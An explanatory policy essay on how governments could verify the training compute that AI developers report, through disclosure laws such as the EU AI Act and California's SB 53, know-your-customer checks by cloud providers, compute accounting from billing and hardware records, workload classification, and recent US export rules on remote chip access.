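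A government could publish only some of the details. It could list the models above a threshold, which would settle most of the cases that Epoch AI could not. It could also release exact totals some time after a model's launch, when they no longer revealed a company's plans. Researchers could then check the regulator's decisions.

### What the laws require

None of the main laws requires developers to publish their training compute. The table compares these laws with the 2023 executive order and the federal bills of 2026.

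| Measure | Threshold | Information owed | Recipient | Does the compute figure become public? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Current and planned training, protection of model weights, safety test results | Federal government | No | No longer in force; President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
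| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notice of crossing the threshold, technical documentation including compute, serious incidents | European Commission, through its AI Office | No, but the Commission must publish a list of covered models | In force |
| EU Code of Practice | Follows the AI Act | Safety frameworks, model reports, a documentation form that includes compute | AI Office | No | Voluntary; in use |
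| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Safety frameworks, transparency reports, serious incidents, risks from internal use | The public for frameworks and transparency reports; the state's Office of Emergency Services for the rest | No | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue | Safety frameworks and serious incidents | The public for frameworks; a new state office for incidents | No | Signed in December 2025; duties begin in January 2027 |
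| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills | None in force | None yet | A proposed regulator in the Commerce Department | No duty in force | Not law |

Executive Order 14110 came closest to the reporting the GovAI researchers described, but Kolt and colleagues noted that it did not specify exactly what the reports had to contain. Executive Order 14148 revoked it on 20 January 2025. Some accounts attribute the revocation to Executive Order 14179, which followed three days later and ordered a review of actions taken under Executive Order 14110.

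The EU's AI Act keeps a model's training compute confidential but makes public whether the model is classified as posing systemic risk. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also record the training compute in technical documentation, which the AI Office can request. The Commission must publish a list of the models it classifies as posing systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. Companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice. Those that sign its safety chapter send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each covered model, and publish summaries if needed to manage the risks.

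California's SB 53 makes more safety information public. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a report when they release a new model. They can remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security. They report serious incidents and risks from models used inside the company to the state in confidence. The law's compute threshold includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, unlike the count Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024. New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

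The three federal bills that Transformer described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) would go beyond reporting. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would all set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might be able to examine training records directly.

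For now, regulators depend on developers' own counts of training compute. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the approaches of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that none had an independent technical way to check a reported figure or to confirm that a developer had disclosed all the training runs it should have.

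## Checking developers' reports through compute providers

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) warned in *Governing Through the Cloud* that developers' own reports may become less reliable as developers gain more reasons to obscure their results. They proposed compute providers, the companies that supply large-scale computing for AI, as a second source.

A compute provider runs the chips, bills customers for them and can cut off access. Governments already give private companies in other industries oversight duties. Airlines verify passengers' identities and refuse boarding in some cases, and banks keep records and look for illicit transfers. A provider knows much less about a model than the developer does, so the provider's records could not replace the developer's report, but a regulator could compare the two.

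### A know-your-customer scheme for computing

In October 2023, Egan and Heim proposed that the US government require compute providers to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks, a practice borrowed from banking, to verify who a customer is and who controls it. US cloud companies then had no obligation to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI chips, so a Chinese company that could not legally buy a chip could rent time on one. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on such rentals, which they thought would lose American companies business. They also saw an advantage in renting, because a provider can end a customer's access at any time, while a government cannot recall an exported chip.

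The scheme begins with a threshold on the total number of operations a customer uses. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, then among the leading models, which would have covered only a handful of models. Because a provider cannot always know a customer's total in advance, it would set warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. If the customer reached the threshold without completing the checks, the provider would cut off the customer's access. Egan and Heim expected few customers to reach the threshold unexpectedly, since anyone who needs thousands of connected chips usually has to book ahead and negotiate with sales staff. They also expected most customers to use either far less than the threshold or far more.

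A customer's total compute can exceed its model's training compute because developers run trials before the final run. Egan and Heim estimated that the total could be two to four times the compute of the final run. A developer that trained a model with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP might have rented between 7.2 × 10^25 and 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. At the upper end, it would cross a customer threshold of 10^26 FLOP even though its model was well below that level. This imprecision is acceptable for deciding whose identity to check, but a regulator would need more information before accusing the developer of misreporting.

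For customers above the threshold, the provider would collect the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address and tax number, and the names of its directors and board members. It would also identify the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately control the company or own at least a quarter of it, and check these details against government registries. The customer would explain in general terms how it planned to use the computing power and whether it planned to sublet any. The provider would then watch for changes, such as a customer that had said it was running a finished model but seemed to be training one.

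The provider would keep records of the customers it had supplied or refused above the threshold, so that investigators could consult them later. It would report customers that matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Possible warning signs include being on a US sanctions or export-control list, close ties to a country of concern, unclear funding, and a request for much more computing than the leading models at the time had needed. The government could then order the provider to pause or stop the service.

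### Lessons from banking

The Bank Secrecy Act has required American banks to report large cash transactions since the 1970s. According to Egan and Heim, regulators did not enforce the rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Egan and Heim concluded that regulators should be willing to impose substantial penalties on compute providers that deliberately break the rules. They also suggested paying whistleblowers, as the US does for tips about money laundering.

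Customers also became more evasive after the penalty. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some customers split large sums into smaller ones. The US later made this practice, known as structuring, a crime. A published compute threshold creates a similar incentive to split compute use into amounts below the threshold.

The checks are also expensive. Egan and Heim cited estimates that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. The US federal budget for 2024 included $229 million for FinCEN, the Treasury unit that enforces the rules. A compute scheme should cost far less as long as its threshold stays high, because it would apply to a few providers and their largest customers, while banks have to check ordinary account holders.

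### Four roles for a provider

*Governing Through the Cloud* followed in March 2024. It set out four roles for compute providers and assessed whether existing technology could support them:

| Role | What the provider does | Feasibility in 2024, according to Heim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Protects models and data from theft | Adequate against opportunistic attackers, but not well-resourced experts |
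| Record keeping | Keeps data on customers and the computing they use | Highly feasible, and largely existing practice |
| Verification | Checks identities, the type of work and the amount of compute | Likely feasible for large training runs, but not for details such as the training data |
| Enforcement | Limits or ends access for customers that break the rules | Highly feasible for whole accounts, but not for individual models |

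Heim and colleagues thought a compute provider should often keep its records and release them to the government only in response to a legal request or a suspected violation. For a very large training run, though, a law could require the provider to report without being asked.

Verifying a developer's report takes more work. Suppose a developer rents enough computing to train a model above the threshold, but tells the provider that it trained several smaller models instead. The provider would compare this explanation with how the developer used the chips, and refer any discrepancy for investigation. A law could also require the developer to prove, before the provider released the computing, that it had notified the government.

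Heim and colleagues wanted to keep verification and enforcement separate, since a government might cut off a customer for other reasons, and a violation might call for a milder response than that. The distinction also matters for reporting, because a provider could check a compute figure without having the power to stop a training run.

### Estimating how much compute a customer used

Providers' billing records show which chips a customer rented, how many and for how long. Heim and colleagues judged this information very difficult or impossible for customers to alter. Providers also know how they have connected the chips, and therefore which ones could have worked together on one model. They usually track power use and network traffic to keep their equipment running. They do not normally see the customer's code or data.

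From these records, a provider can carry out what Heim and colleagues call compute accounting, an estimate of how many operations a customer has used. The simplest version applies the hardware formula, with an assumed rate of utilisation. As an example, Heim and colleagues wrote that a customer would need around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days, at 34 per cent utilisation, to meet the US executive order's threshold of 10^26 operations. They did not give the chip's speed. If its peak is about 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s, the usual figure for calculations with 16-bit numbers, the total is:

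60,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.34 × (90 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP

This is about 60 per cent more than 10^26. The numbers differ because 10^26 is the legal threshold that the example was meant to reach, and Heim and colleagues did not present it as the product of the other figures. At the assumed speed, the cluster would pass the threshold after about 57 days, and about 38,000 chips could reach it in 90 days.

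The provider's bill does not include the utilisation rate, so billing records alone give only an upper limit on the operations performed, which for the same cluster is 4.6 × 10^26. That limit can show that a customer stayed below a threshold, but it is much less useful for detecting underreporting. If the developer reported 8 × 10^25 operations, the implied utilisation rate would be 17 per cent. That is low enough to justify questions, but the chips might have been idle or doing other work.

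A provider can narrow the range by measuring what the hardware does. AI chips contain counters that record the instructions they carry out, and memory traffic gives another indication. Power use is a rougher guide because it is not exactly proportional to the work done. Heim and colleagues thought such measurements could be very precise, but even a perfect count of a customer's operations gives only an upper limit on the compute used for any one model.

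### Identifying what the computing was for

Compute accounting measures the size of a workload (a computing task or set of tasks) but not its type. To identify the type, the provider needs workload classification, which uses technical signs of what the chips are doing.

In 2024, Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate. The chips would exchange data in regular patterns and have little contact with the internet. The researchers interviewed six commercial compute providers, large and small, and learned that companies often already collected data on chip use and network traffic to improve their services.

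The main evidence that classification can work comes from the MIT Supercloud Dataset, a public collection of more than 3,000 workloads on AI chips. Software trained on this data distinguished AI workloads across ten model designs with 95 per cent accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubted that it would do as well in a commercial data centre. In most such studies, the researchers had run the workloads themselves, probably with more uniform software and data than real customers use, and had tested only a few types and sizes of hardware.

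Even a 5 per cent error rate might be too high if each mistake could lead to a report to a regulator. Suppose a provider's software examines 1,000 large workloads, ten of which are training runs that the law covers, and misclassifies 5 per cent of the covered runs and 5 per cent of the rest. It will flag nine or ten of the covered runs, but also about 50 other workloads, so more than four in five of its warnings will be false. These numbers are illustrative, but the problem is serious in any search for rare events.

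Heim and colleagues therefore proposed using classification alongside other checks. The provider would verify the customer's identity, ask what the computing was for, compare the answer with the technical signs, and follow up doubtful cases. The researchers also warned that the signs would change as training methods changed. The growth of reinforcement learning since then may make training look more like ordinary use of a model, because the model generates many answers while it learns.

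Some customers might deliberately disguise their work. Heim and colleagues argued that this would usually make training less efficient, which is expensive when a run already costs tens of millions of dollars, and that providers should test their methods against such attempts. Ansari found in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested how well classification holds up against deliberate evasion. He considered it ready to use where customers cooperate, but thought it still needed engineering work to resist evasion.

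### Limits of checks by providers

Privacy is one limit on these checks. Cloud companies promise not to look at customers' code and data, and Heim and colleagues considered it unacceptable to require them to look. Even usage records could expose commercial plans, and foreign customers may worry about what a US provider would pass to its government. European judges have twice struck down agreements for transferring personal data to the United States.

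Heim and colleagues replied that the scheme would cover a few large companies, whose data usually has less legal protection than individuals' data. Providers could rely on basic usage data and report only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. They could report customers in allied countries to those customers' own governments. To check more detailed claims, such as whether a developer had run a particular safety test, Heim and colleagues suggested confidential computing. This uses protected areas of a chip to prove a fact about a task without revealing the code or data. The H100 chip already has such an area, but in 2024 no one had fully validated the method for this purpose.

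A more serious limit is that many leading developers own their data centres or have close financial ties to their compute provider. Google builds data centres for its own AI, and in 2024 OpenAI relied on Microsoft, and Anthropic on Amazon, as both investor and compute provider. Heim and colleagues acknowledged that such partners have unusually strong reasons to collude on false reports. They suggested direct inspections, protection for whistleblowers, licences for providers and rules to keep providers independent of their customers. They also wanted the rules to cover a company's internal computing, so that it could not avoid them by saying it had no customer.

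These measures are reasonable, but most require the government to do the checking itself. When one company both trains the model and runs the chips, its billing records are another form of self-report. The provider scheme therefore works better for independent developers that rent computing power than for some of the companies that have the most of it.

The 2023 executive order would have given the government a partial check by requiring owners of very large computing clusters to report that the clusters existed and where they were. The requirement applied to clusters with fast networking and a capacity of 10^20 operations a second. At the peak speed assumed above, that capacity takes about 101,000 H100s, so the owner of the cluster of 60,000 would not have had to report it, even though it could train a model above 10^26 FLOP in two months. Heim and colleagues noted that the threshold would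 miss some clusters capable of training frontier models.

A customer could also divide its work among several providers, none of which would see the whole. Heim and colleagues replied that few providers have enough suitable chips. They argued that hiding a next-generation run would take more than ten providers if the threshold was set slightly above existing models, since each new generation had needed about ten times more compute than the last. This argument is persuasive for runs far above the threshold but not for those just over it, where two or three providers might be enough. Heim and colleagues also wanted providers to share information securely and to record both the speed and the total amount of computing each customer rents. A high speed could reveal a large project even if no single provider's total crossed the threshold. However, competition law may restrict what rival providers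 can tell each other, and Egan and Heim asked US authorities to publish guidance on this.

Finally, developers and providers could move to countries with weaker rules. Both papers called for international agreement, perhaps through a body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. Heim and colleagues also considered allowing exports of advanced chips only to countries that adopted the oversight rules. They warned that this could harm the American chip industry and would work only while the US and its partners kept their lead in chips.

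Governments might not rely on providers in any such agreement. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements, only two of which include KYC checks by compute providers. The paper also notes that many AI chips have no publicly known owner, which limits how many chips a duty on providers can cover.

### What became of the US proposal

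The United States came close to adopting a version of the scheme. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, a January 2024 proposal by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, would have required US cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The bureau based it on President Trump's January 2021 order and President Biden's 2023 order. Providers would also have had to report any transaction they knew could result in a foreign customer training a large AI model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, a provider that deliberately ignored the signs would have counted as knowing.

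The proposal was broader than the GovAI researchers had envisaged. Its identity checks applied to all foreign customers, however little computing they used. Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* noted that it even covered services such as domain name resolution, which helps computers find websites. The proposal also included audits, government approval of each company's identification programme, and criminal penalties. But it left out American developers, whom Heim and colleagues wanted to include because their models could pose similar risks.

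The rule was still a proposal in March 2025, according to the entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. By then President Trump had revoked the 2023 order, one of the two orders the rule was based on. Ansari wrote that the 2023 order had shown that reporting by cloud providers was operationally feasible. But the order had not shown this for reports about customers' training runs, because the rule requiring them had not taken effect when it was revoked.

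US policy has since returned to KYC through export controls. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026) made certain chip sales to China conditional on the recipient screening remote users under "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures". A broader change followed in November. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that the Commerce Department had held since 2009 that renting out cloud computing was not an export. Data centres abroad could therefore rent chips to companies in countries where exporting the chips required a licence.

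The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrowed this gap on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply significant computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres and exporters must investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership from those countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres that already supplied such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

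The new rule uses a different kind of threshold from the one Egan and Heim proposed. It applies above 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each value it processes. An H100 scores about 989 × 16, or 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. At 34 per cent utilisation, those chips would take more than 12 years to perform 10^26 operations. The rule therefore reaches much smaller customers than a frontier training threshold would. It requires information about who is using the chips and how much capacity they have, but nobody has to count the operations used to train a model.

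It also does not add the independent check of developers' figures that Ansari found missing in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom in April 2026. The UK was then relying on voluntary testing agreements. Technology only partly explains the gap, since Ansari rated providers' billing and usage records as ready for oversight now and KYC checks as achievable in the near term. Once it had the legal power and the staff, a government could start comparing those records with reports from developers that rent their chips from an independent provider.
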